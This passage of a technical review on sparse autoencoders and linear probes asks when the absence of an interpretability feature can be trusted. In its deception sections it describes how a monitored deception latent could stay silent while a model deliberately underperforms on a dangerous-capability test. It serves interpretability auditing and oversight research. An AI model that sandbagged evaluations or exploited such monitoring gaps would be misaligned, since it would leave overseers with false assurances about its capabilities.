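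| Dictionary | Alive latents | Approximate floor | Concept's frequency ÷ floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1M | 1.03 million | once in 1.03 million tokens | 0.17 |
| 4M | 2.73 million | once in 2.73 million tokens | 0.45 |
| 34M | 11.7 million | once in 11.7 million tokens | 1.96 |

The concept is about six times too rare for the 1M dictionary, so an auditor should expect to find no latent for it there. It is about half as common as the 4M dictionary requires, so a latent is less likely than not. It is about twice as common as the 34M dictionary's floor, so a latent is more likely than not. An auditor who stopped after the first two dictionaries could easily report that the feature is absent when the third would probably contain it. Using nominal width instead of the number of alive latents would also mislead her, because it would set the 34M dictionary's floor at one occurrence in 34 million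 tokens.

The floor is approximate, since some concepts below it have latents and some above it do not. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled each dictionary's frequencies by its number of alive latents, the three curves roughly overlapped, and the chance of a concept having a latent rose gradually with frequency in an S-shaped curve.

The floor of the 34M dictionary is also near the limit of what the check for dead latents can detect, because the check used a sample of ten million tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of not firing in the sample ($e^{-10/12}\approx0.43$), and the check would then count it as dead even though it works. This probably matters little for these dictionaries, since a latent usually fires on more than a concept's name. A dictionary meant to catch concepts that occur once in a billion tokens would need a much larger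 sample.

### Why rarity matters

The training objective gives a simple explanation. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat each feature as either present or absent, and let feature $i$ be present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens. A dictionary with no latent for it pays an error of 1 each time the feature occurs. With a latent, it pays only the sparsity price $\lambda$. Adding the latent therefore lowers the average loss by

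$$p_i(1-\lambda)$$

Since $\lambda$ is the same for every feature, the best use of $N$ latents is to cover the $N$ most frequent features, regardless of how much each one matters for safety.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the measured rule is connected to Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common item has a frequency of roughly $c/i$ for some constant $c$. If we also assume that features follow this law, the rarest feature that $A$ latents can cover has frequency $c/A$. This is close to the measured rule, whose threshold corresponds to $c$ slightly below 1.

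The rule could fail if some features have more than one dimension. If a model represents a property as a position on a circle, a dictionary can cover the circle with many latents, each for a short arc, much like the curve in the Apollo post. Every extra latent lowers the loss a little. If the property is common enough, these small reductions can be larger than the reduction from the first latent for a rare feature.

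Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature behaved like this, and a dictionary with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. In their simulation, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-1.5}$, so the rarest feature the dictionary found was about 190 times as common as the rarest it would have found with one latent per feature ($(100/3)^{1.5}\approx190$). An auditor who counted alive latents would badly overestimate how many rare features such a dictionary covers.

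They don't know whether real dictionaries have this problem. Their best evidence against it comes from small test dictionaries, which stopped adding latents at about two per dimension when a feature varied in strength as well as position, a setup they consider more realistic. They also looked for groups of latents with nearly identical directions. They found few in dictionaries for Gemma 2 and more in one for a vision model, though those could have been duplicates.

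It also matters which text the concept is rare in. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text similar to the language model's training data, so they could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the model's data or in the dictionary's made the difference. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) varied only the dictionary's data. They started from a dictionary with 16,384 latents for Gemma-2b, a small Google model, and trained it further on 13.9 million tokens of physics-related text retrieved from a general web collection. For comparison, they trained another copy on the whole collection.

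Muhamed and colleagues counted a physics token as covered if it was among the ten tokens that any one latent promoted most. The specialised dictionary covered significantly more of the rare tokens than a general dictionary of the same width. The training text must therefore affect which rare concepts a dictionary captures, so an auditor with a particular worry can look for rarer concepts related to it without adding latents. The paper mentions detecting deception as a possible use, but its experiments concern physics, toxic text and gender bias. The method also needs a few examples of the concept to start from, so it is less help with dangers that nobody has thought of.

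Other work supports the link with frequency less directly. The 2026 study of vision models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, reports that a dictionary learned no dedicated latent for purple underparts on birds, which very few of the photographs showed. In *Position* (2025), repeated training runs on data with known true features recovered the more frequent features more consistently, and this link was stronger in larger dictionaries. None of these studies remeasures the 50% point, so the rule's numbers still come from one model and one team.

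### Broad deception and a rare form of it

Templeton and colleagues list ten latents under deception and social manipulation, nine from the 34M dictionary and one from the 1M. Their labels include people tricking others, institutions misleading the public, getting close to someone for an ulterior motive, and lying about what one has done. The 1M latent is for seeming benign while being dangerous. Two of the labels, expressing an opinion and expressing empathy, don't sound like deception, and none of the ten mentions an AI system. The 1M dictionary also has a latent for betrayal, which the team lists under power-seeking. They found latents like these mainly with prompts aimed at particular topics, not with the completeness test, so the list doesn't show what each dictionary lacks.

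If passages about deception of any kind occur once in 10,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they are about 100 times as frequent as the floor of the smallest dictionary. The frequency rule then predicts that all three dictionaries have at least one latent for the topic.

One rare concept is an AI system deliberately failing a test of its abilities so that its developers will underestimate it. If text about this occurs once in 50 million tokens (another guess), the concept is about 49 times too rare for the 1M dictionary, 18 times for the 4M and 4 times for the 34M. A dictionary would need about 50 million alive latents to have one for this concept, or roughly 143 million in total if 65% were dead. An auditor who found no such latent in any of the three dictionaries would learn almost nothing about whether the model represents the concept, because the rule predicts that result even if it does.

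Both predictions extrapolate far from the concepts the team tested. A text search can count how often "beryllium" appears, but the frequency of deception is hard even to define, because deception has many names and a story can describe it without using any of them. The rule also applies to text about deception rather than to the model's own deceptive behavior.

Latents sometimes generalise far beyond their training text. Latents trained only on text also fired on relevant images, and one for security vulnerabilities responded both to discussion of them and to vulnerable code. The rule therefore seems too pessimistic about finding a latent for Claude 3 Sonnet misleading a user. Taken literally, it predicts that no dictionary would contain one, however wide, because the training text had no conversations in the format the model uses with people. Templeton and colleagues hope that abstract discussion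 of a danger in the training text might be enough to catch real instances, but they call the evidence for such generalisation very preliminary.

Their worry that dictionaries might group concepts of dishonesty in different ways also affects the prediction. Suppose there are ten rare forms of deception, each occurring once in 50 million tokens. A dictionary that gives each form its own latent has to represent concepts that rare. One that groups all ten only has to represent something that occurs once in five million tokens, which the 34M dictionary could do but the other two could not. The auditor would then find a latent, but she couldn't tell from it which of the ten forms was present.

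A dictionary may also represent the rare form of a concept only as a combination of latents, as in the team's example of New York City. The concept of deliberately failing a test, for instance, could appear as latents for pretending, exams and AI systems that are active together.

Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features the model had, so they could not say what fraction they had found. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short, though they doubted that "all the features" was the right way to think about it. They expected that covering every layer would take much more computing power than training the model itself.

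If the number of latents needed grows in proportion to a concept's rarity, and a dictionary has to see each feature a fixed number of times to learn it, then the amount of training text needed grows in proportion to rarity too. Compute depends on the product of latents and text, so a concept ten times as rare takes about 100 times as much. Going from the rarest concepts the 34M dictionary can be expected to cover to concepts that occur once in a billion tokens would multiply the compute by about 7,000, if the share of dead latents stayed the same. For a concept that rare, an auditor would do better to enrich the training text with examples of it or train a probe than to train a wider dictionary.

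## GPT-2 and Gemma 2: features that split, combine or stop firing

Experiments on two smaller models, OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B, show that widening a dictionary changes existing latents as well as adding new ones. An auditor therefore can't just train the widest dictionary her budget allows and ignore narrower ones. The frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't address this problem, because it covers only what extra width adds.

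### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues studied whether the extra latents in a wider dictionary carry new information or repackage information already in a narrower one. They trained eight dictionaries on activations from one layer of GPT-2 Small, using the same text and sparsity penalty and doubling the width each time, from 768 latents to 98,304. For Gemma 2 2B, they used two public dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

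Their method, stitching, moves latents from one dictionary into another. This is possible because a rebuilt activation is a sum with one term per latent, so researchers can add a term from a second dictionary and see what happens to the error. It goes as follows:

1. Take a latent from the wider dictionary and compute the cosine similarity between its direction and every direction in the narrower one (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Keep the highest value.
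2. Insert that latent, by itself, into the narrower dictionary and measure whether the reconstruction error falls or rises.
3. Repeat for all latents, and find the similarity at which the usual result changes from a fall to a rise. This is the threshold.
4. Call the latents below the threshold novel latents and the ones above it reconstruction latents.
5. Add all the novel latents to the narrower dictionary. Then swap in the reconstruction latents, each time removing the similar latents that they replace.

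A novel latent usually lowers the error because it adds information that the narrower dictionary lost. A reconstruction latent usually raises the error because the narrower dictionary already has its information, so the sum counts it twice.

The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 (an angle of about 45 degrees) and 0.4 for Gemma 2. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on the same work, give the counts for the step from 768 to 1,536 latents:

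| Latents in the wider dictionary | Error falls | Error rises | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novel (similarity up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction (similarity above 0.7) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

About 43% of the wider dictionary's latents were novel, and adding all of them cut the narrower dictionary's error by almost 10%. The threshold works well for novel latents, 96% of which lowered the error. But about a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error, and these presumably carry something new. The post calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary.

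One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the narrower dictionary fires on words like "suggest" and "note", and its similarity is only 0.35. When the "make sure" latent was active, the wider dictionary's error was 0.29 higher than when it was inactive, and the narrower dictionary's was 0.59 higher, about twice the increase. Someone who searched the narrower dictionary for a "make sure" latent would not have found one, even though the activations carried that feature.

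Reconstruction latents have the opposite effect on a search, most simply through feature splitting. The 768-latent dictionary had a single weekday latent, while the 49,152-latent dictionary had separate latents for individual days and a few that each covered several days. Bussmann and Leask report that the old weekday direction is close to the average of the single-day directions. The larger dictionary can therefore still express "weekday", but a search for one latent that fires on every weekday might well fail.

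### Latents made of other latents

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the narrower dictionary instead of one. Combination explains this, but splitting doesn't. For example, a single "blue square" latent can replace separate latents for colour and shape.

To test the idea, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the 49,152 directions of a wide GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. The second dictionary had 2,304 units, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width, which suggests that the wide dictionary's latents are partly combinations of concepts that a narrower one keeps separate.

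The team also tested whether a latent could be identified from its meta-latents. Given descriptions of one latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the meta-latents explained only about 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The rest could be noise or whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, so it would be too strong to say that the wide dictionary's latents are only combinations of meta-latents.

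### Absence at one width and at another

A narrower dictionary may lack a latent because it lost the information, as with "make sure", while a wider dictionary may lack a general latent only because the information is now spread over specific or compound latents. A latent's absence at one width therefore doesn't show whether a wider or narrower dictionary would have it.

Leask and colleagues also measured how well the single best latent in each GPT-2 dictionary performed on eight classification tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy did not rise or fall consistently with width, and the pattern differed from task to task. So neither a larger nor a smaller dictionary seems to be the safer choice for an auditor.

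She can use reconstruction error to tell the two kinds of absence apart. If a dictionary has no deception latent and reconstructs deceptive passages much worse than a wider dictionary does (relative to how each handles ordinary text), it has probably lost some information. If it reconstructs them about as well, the information is probably in other latents. This test requires examples she can confidently label as deceptive, which are scarce for deception by the model itself.

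She can also search several widths together. A commenter on the stitching post points out that at any one width, some features are split too finely and others are too rare to appear yet. Bussmann and Leask pooled the novel latents from several GPT-2 dictionaries into one with about 40,000 latents, and it reconstructed activations better than their dictionary with 98,304. Part of the reason is that many more of its latents fire at once, which makes the comparison uneven but hardly matters for a search.

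### Absorption

An auditor who finds no general latent at least knows to look for specific ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that is harder to notice. A general latent exists and looks right, but it doesn't fire on certain cases because a more specific latent fires on them instead.

They studied this using a task with unambiguous answers, naming the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples followed by a new word, and collected the activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the latent that best matched it. In one dictionary with about 16,000 latents, the best match for S was latent 6510, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. No dictionary they tested performed as well as the probes.

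Latent 6510 fired on most words that begin with S, but not on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the probe for S classified it correctly. A different latent, 1085, fired on "short" and its variants. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly. It therefore contributed about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 normally would.

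Chanin and colleagues then set latents to zero one at a time. Zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the right letter. The effect disappeared when they removed the S component from the latent's direction before zeroing it. So the model was using the information about the letter S, but the dictionary represented it in a latent that anyone reading its top examples would label "short".

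The sparsity penalty explains why. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the direction for the general property "starts with S" and $\mathbf{s}$ the direction for the specific word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. On "short", the activation is $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$. A dictionary with one clean latent for each would fire both at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. Now let the general latent's encoder weights be $\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{s}$, and let the specific latent's direction be $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$. The general latent computes

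$$(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{s})\cdot(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s})=1-1=0$$

and stays silent, while the specific latent fires at 1 and rebuilds the activation perfectly. The penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$, since $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$ has length $\sqrt{2}$. On other S words the activation contains $\mathbf{g}$ without $\mathbf{s}$, so the general latent computes 1 and fires as usual. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for a penalty that ignores the length of the direction, in which case the saving is larger.

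An experiment on artificial data with four known features confirmed this. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one feature (the specific one) occurred only alongside another (the general one), absorption appeared. Weaker absorption remained when the specific feature accompanied the general one 95% of the time. The general latent then fired at about two thirds of its normal strength when both features were present. Absorption could therefore affect a concept like deception, even though its subtypes are unlikely to form a perfect hierarchy.

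Absorption appeared in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with both width and sparsity. The count is probably too low, because it includes a case only if the main latents don't fire at all and one other latent clearly dominates. But spelling is an unusual concept, since every word has a first letter and many words have latents of their own, so the rate for deception could be quite different.

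*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of dictionary size in a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent dictionary had a latent for female words that fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a 1,000-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because that name had its own latent.

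### A deception latent at three widths

Suppose a model represents deception as a general property, and represents something more specific when it deliberately fails a test of its abilities. Suppose also that these failures make up 5% of the deceptive cases an auditor has collected, and that a latent passes her check if it fires on at least 90% of all the cases. Three dictionaries for this model might look like this:

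| Dictionary | Relevant latents | Search for a general deception latent | During a deliberately failed test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | One for deception | Succeeds, fires on 100% of cases | The deception latent fires |
| Medium | One for deception, one for failing tests | Succeeds, fires on 95% of cases | Only the test latent fires |
| Wide | Several for specific kinds of deception | Fails | Only the test latent fires |

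The model is the same in every row. The auditor's search fails with the wide dictionary only because each latent covers too few of the cases. With the narrow dictionary, she would find no latent for deliberately failed tests, though the general latent still fires on them.

The medium dictionary seems the most dangerous. Its deception latent passes her check with a sensitivity of 95%, but it never fires on deliberately failed tests. If she then monitors this latent while the model takes a test of dangerous capabilities, it won't fire whether or not the model is holding back. Because the latent passed her check, she will conclude that the model isn't holding back.

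Reading the deception latent's top examples wouldn't reveal the gap, and the test latent's label might not either. If the test latent's top examples are mostly about students and exams, its label may not mention deception, just as nobody would guess from the word "short" that latent 1085 carries information about the letter S. Combination makes this worse, because a wide dictionary might have compound latents, such as one for lying in a job interview, whose labels mention only the interview.

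The auditor can protect herself by measuring sensitivity separately for each kind of deception. When the general latent misses a known case, she can also check which latents fire on it and set them to zero one at a time, as Chanin and colleagues did. Neither step helps with kinds of deception she has no examples of.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues think these problems may come from the training method rather than from a deep property of language models. They propose a Matryoshka SAE, a dictionary made of smaller dictionaries nested inside one another. Their version for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 latents. During training, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct each activation by themselves, as did the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes, and the loss added up the errors at every size.

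This changes the incentive in the "short" example. Suppose the general latent is in the first group and the specific one is in a later group. When only the first group is available, a general latent that fires on "short" reconstructs $\mathbf{g}$ and leaves a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the squared error is 2, and the specific latent can't reduce that error because it isn't in the smallest dictionary.

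With an average of 40 latents active per token, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, against 0.49 for a standard dictionary of comparable design. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the standard one spread the information over three. It also held steady or improved on most measures as width grew, whereas other designs often got worse. However, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. The tradeoff looks good for an auditor, because losing two percentage points of explained variance matters much less than having a latent that misses half of its cases.

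*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same kinds of improvement but adds that nesting does not fully resolve the problems. The protection also depends on the general latent being in an earlier group than the specific one. If both are in the same group, every nested dictionary contains either both or neither, and the old incentive returns. The first groups presumably contain the concepts that reduce the error most, which tend to be common ones. These might include deception as a topic, but deception by the model itself could be so rare that its general latent, if there is one, ends up in the last group with its subtypes.

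Two 2026 papers report less absorption with other remedies. *C²R* adds a loss term that encourages a dictionary to use latents consistently across examples, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* disrupts the patterns of words that occur together in the training text.

### Sparsity and random seeds

Width isn't the only setting that changes which latents appear. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when the sparsity price makes a dictionary merge related concepts into one shared direction. (They call this absorption too, but it differs from the case of latent 6510.) Suppose $k$ related concepts are active together, and each adds a part of size $\alpha$ that the shared direction doesn't capture. If every active latent costs $\lambda$ regardless of its strength, separate latents cost $k\lambda$ with no error. One shared latent costs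 $\lambda$ and leaves a squared error of $k\alpha^2$. Sharing is cheaper when

$$\lambda>\frac{k\,\alpha^2}{k-1}$$

For two kinds of deception with $\alpha=0.5$, the boundary is a price of 0.5. At the same width, a price of 0.6 favours one general latent, while 0.4 favours two specific ones. On synthetic data, the switch came within 15% of the predicted price in all 30 settings tested.

Too much sparsity can also corrupt latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. A dictionary limited to 5 active latents mixed correlated features together, but its reconstruction error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary with the correct directions and the same limit. Someone choosing by reconstruction error would have picked the wrong dictionary. They estimate that around 200 active latents per token is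 best for the layers they studied in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B (a small model from Meta), and note that many public dictionaries use fewer than 100.

The best setting may depend on the concept, since Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at settings of roughly 25 to 100. They also found that latents in the sparser dictionaries had few false alarms but many misses, which makes those dictionaries poorly suited to showing that a feature is absent.

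Dictionaries trained with the same settings can still learn different features if their random seeds differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that just 30% of the latents were shared across runs. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width, 94% of latents had a counterpart above their threshold. The two studies used different models and widths, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The training method may explain part of the gap, because Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between dictionaries trained with the kind of penalty used for GPT-2 than between those that keep a fixed number of latents active.

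In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable latents, which appear in some training runs but not others, often lie in a small group of dimensions that recurs across runs but that each run divides into latents differently. They also found that stable latents carry most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. This only partly reassures an auditor, because the latent for a rare kind of deception could be unstable. If she finds no deception latent in one run, a fairly simple check is to repeat the training with a few new seeds.

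## Harmful intent: linear probes against sparse dictionaries

Trying more seeds or widths helps an auditor only if she can tell when a dictionary has missed something. A linear probe provides a check that doesn't depend on what the dictionary learned. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared how well the two methods detect harmful intent in user prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results as *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team cut back its basic research on SAEs partly because of these results.

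### The DeepMind study

The team used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a Google chat model. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, whether or not the model would comply, so the concept was the user's intent rather than the model's.

For training, the team took harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. It added jailbreaks (text meant to make a model drop its safeguards) to some harmful requests. It also turned some requests into innocent tasks, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. To test whether a probe generalised, the team used other sources, other jailbreaks and other innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. The data comprised 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same sources, and 3,850 unfamiliar examples.

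The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public collection. They were trained on the chat model's activations, but on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without the model's replies. The team suspected that this put the dictionaries at a disadvantage, so it also fine-tuned them on real chat data. The post doesn't give the dictionaries' widths for this comparison, but another of its experiments used a dictionary with about 131,000 latents at the same layer.

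Each score below is an AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A dense probe uses the whole activation, and a sparse probe uses only a few latents. The team also trained dense probes on the activations rebuilt by the dictionaries, and reported how much lower these scored than the original probe. For these probes, the table shows the original probe's score minus that loss. The team reported the sparse probes' scores in graphs.

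| What the probe reads | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The activation (dense probe) | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Rebuilt activation, original dictionary | 0.998 | about 0.95 |
| Rebuilt activation, fine-tuned dictionary | 0.998 | about 0.96 |
| About 20 latents | Near perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Best single latent | Could not fit even the training set | Below the dense probe, though sometimes close after fine-tuning |

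### Missing, spread out or lost

An auditor who looked for a single latent that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones would have found none that did it well. She could correctly report that the dictionary lacked such a latent. But it would be false to claim that the network didn't represent the distinction, because the dense probe's score shows that the activations carried that information.

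On familiar prompts, the information was mostly spread over several latents. About 20 of them together fit the training data, and using the rebuilt activations lowered AUC by only about 0.002.

Reconstruction error also seems to matter on unfamiliar prompts. The dense probe misranked about one pair in a thousand, while a probe trained on the original dictionary's reconstructed activations misranked about one in twenty. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that the dictionary discards relevant information. That is the most likely explanation, but the second probe may also have learned a direction that worked on the training prompts but not on the new ones. Training a new probe on reconstructed activations from the unfamiliar prompts would help distinguish the two explanations.

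### Results on 113 other tasks

One concept in one model may not be representative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. The comparison used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. The sparse probes read 16 or 128 latents.

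The study tested whether adding sparse probes to a set of five ordinary methods would improve results. For each task, it selected the method that did best on validation data and scored that method on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, a sparse probe was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding sparse probes slightly lowered average performance.

They had expected dictionaries to help under harder conditions, where a dense probe might latch onto the wrong pattern. So they tried four:

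- Scarce data, with as few as 2 training examples and at most 1,024.
- Unbalanced classes, with positive examples making up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- Wrong labels, with up to half of them flipped.
- Shifted test data, such as translated prompts, for eight of the tasks.

Sparse probes gave no average advantage in any of them, and on shifted data they often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression. The team also checked an earlier Anthropic result in which dictionaries did slightly better. Sparse probes won 2.2% of tasks when they read latents from only the last token of the prompt, and 19.6% when they read latents from every token. Their share fell to 8.7% against a better dense probe that also read every token.

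*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication from that year, though it covers a broader task. It shows that dense probes don't always outperform dictionary probes. Fomin trained both kinds to detect malicious prompts, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails, and tested each probe on a dataset excluded from its training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the dense probe reached an AUC of 0.912 and the dictionary probe 0.838, although the two read different layers. On the larger Gemma 3 27B, the dictionary probe did better, with an accuracy of 76% compared with 68% for the dense probe.

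### Why a latent might be missing

In the DeepMind study, fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data closed about half of the gap. Adding the probes' training prompts to that data made no significant difference, so a lack of relevant examples probably doesn't explain the rest.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary width mattered little on average across their tasks, while dictionaries with more latents active at once did better. This is consistent with the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, which concerns whether a rare concept gets a latent at all. An auditor looking for a common concept, such as harmful requests, may gain little from a wider dictionary.

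A latent can also be narrower than its label. One latent in the 131,000-latent dictionary detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Another latent detected Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label described names of researchers and scientific authors, so anyone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

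The DeepMind team offers four explanations of its own, and suspects a mixture:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no small set of latents for it.
- The basic concepts may exist, but the dictionary's latents may capture them poorly.
- The dictionary may lack some of the directions it needs.
- The dictionary may represent misleading patterns in the training data just as well as the real signal, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the signal.

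Only the third is a missing feature in the ordinary sense. The team cites a survey by Sharkey and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), for more problems with dictionaries.

Under the first explanation, people and models may divide the world differently. A reader of the post imagines that the model has a concept, "schmarmful intent", that matches the benchmark's labels 98% of the time. A dictionary that found this concept would describe the model correctly but still score lower than a probe trained on the labels. The reader suggests testing whether latents predict the model's later behavior, such as refusals, instead of human labels. This would suit an audit better, because the danger comes from the concept the model acts on.

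Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones even if the dictionary were perfect. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. Neel Nanda, of the DeepMind team, replied that he would have accepted sparse probes doing slightly worse than dense ones. To him, a large gap implied that the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept for the model or because the dictionaries were bad. The dispute matters less for claims of absence than for the future of SAEs, because on either account the auditor finds no good latent for something detectable in the activations.

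### What a successful probe proves

A probe that works on new examples shows that its layer contains information that correlates with the concept, but the correlation may be superficial. In an early version of the DeepMind data, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team noticed this because one of the best latents for the task seemed to detect question marks, and then cleaned the data. The dense probe also benefited from the clean-up, so the comparison slightly understates how useful the dictionary was.

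*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared probes for harmful requests with classifiers that saw only the text. The training prompts came in contrasting pairs, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words alone didn't show which requests were harmful. On prompts like these, the probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On prompts from other sources, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that sounded harmful but weren't, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. Tsatsos also cites a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues in which simple word counts detected malicious inputs as well as probes did.

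The DeepMind probe looks better than this, since its training data included harmful-sounding text in innocent tasks and it still scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. Comparing it with a text-only classifier on the same prompts would have made the case stronger. Testing on whole unseen datasets is also harder. Fomin's dense probe for Llama scored 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when they came from different ones. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time using the latents alone.

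Even a probe that tracks the right concept doesn't show that the model uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B as the model judged statements true or false after being told to answer incorrectly. They ranked 16,384 latents by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each latent. Only 2 latents were in the top 16 of both rankings.

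They then removed groups of latents from the activations. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer on 6%, and removing random ones changed it on 1%. Removing the probe-only latents affected the probe's output more than the model's behaviour, so much of what a probe detects can be incidental to what the model does. The study covers one probe and one model, but an auditor can run the same kind of test on a probe for harmful intent.

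### What a failed probe proves

A probe's failure does not prove that the model lacks the concept, because results for the same model can depend on which token the probe reads. When Fomin held out HarmBench, the probe on Llama's last layer caught 43% of its harmful requests when reading the last token of the user's message, and 65% when reading a few tokens later, just before the model's reply.

The training data also matters, because a probe that learned one dataset's quirks will fail on another even if the model represents the concept in both. So does the choice of layer. In a discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's summary of their study, a commenter objects that they used one layer for every task. Some concepts might have a clean latent only at another layer, and a dense probe can make up for this by combining many weakly related signals.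 Someone replying agrees in principle but doubts that using one layer made much difference.

Finally, the concept may be present in a form that no linear probe can read, as in the four-corner example. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that superposition can have the same effect. For example, suppose two concepts have the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a third has the direction $(0.7,\ 0.7)$. If each concept is either absent or present at strength 1, the third concept alone gives an activation of $(0.7,\ 0.7)$. This point lies on the line between $(0,0)$, where nothing is present, and $(1,1)$, where only the first two are present, so no linear probe can put it on one side and both ends on the other. A decoder given all three directions and the possible strengths can still identify the third concept.

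A failed probe therefore supports a statement like "logistic regression on layer 20, trained on these prompts, did not detect harmful intent in those prompts". A researcher can strengthen that statement by varying the layer, position, data and decoder, although success with a more powerful decoder is weaker evidence about the model.

### Known and unknown concepts

Defenders of dictionaries reply that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out that in probing the researcher names the concept in advance. A dictionary is at a disadvantage there because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. They think dictionaries work best when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept matters, for example when studying what makes people click on a headline. Kantamneni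 and colleagues partly agree, since dictionaries helped them find labelling errors and misleading patterns in their datasets, although ordinary probes could find the same problems once the team knew how to look.

This is a reasonable defence of dictionaries, but it gives little support to the claim that a model has no harmful-intent feature. That claim is about a concept chosen in advance, and Peng and colleagues accept that dictionaries may do worse on tasks of that kind. If labelled examples exist, an auditor should train a probe before reporting that a feature is absent. She can still use the dictionary to look for dangers she hadn't thought of and for flaws in the probe's training data.

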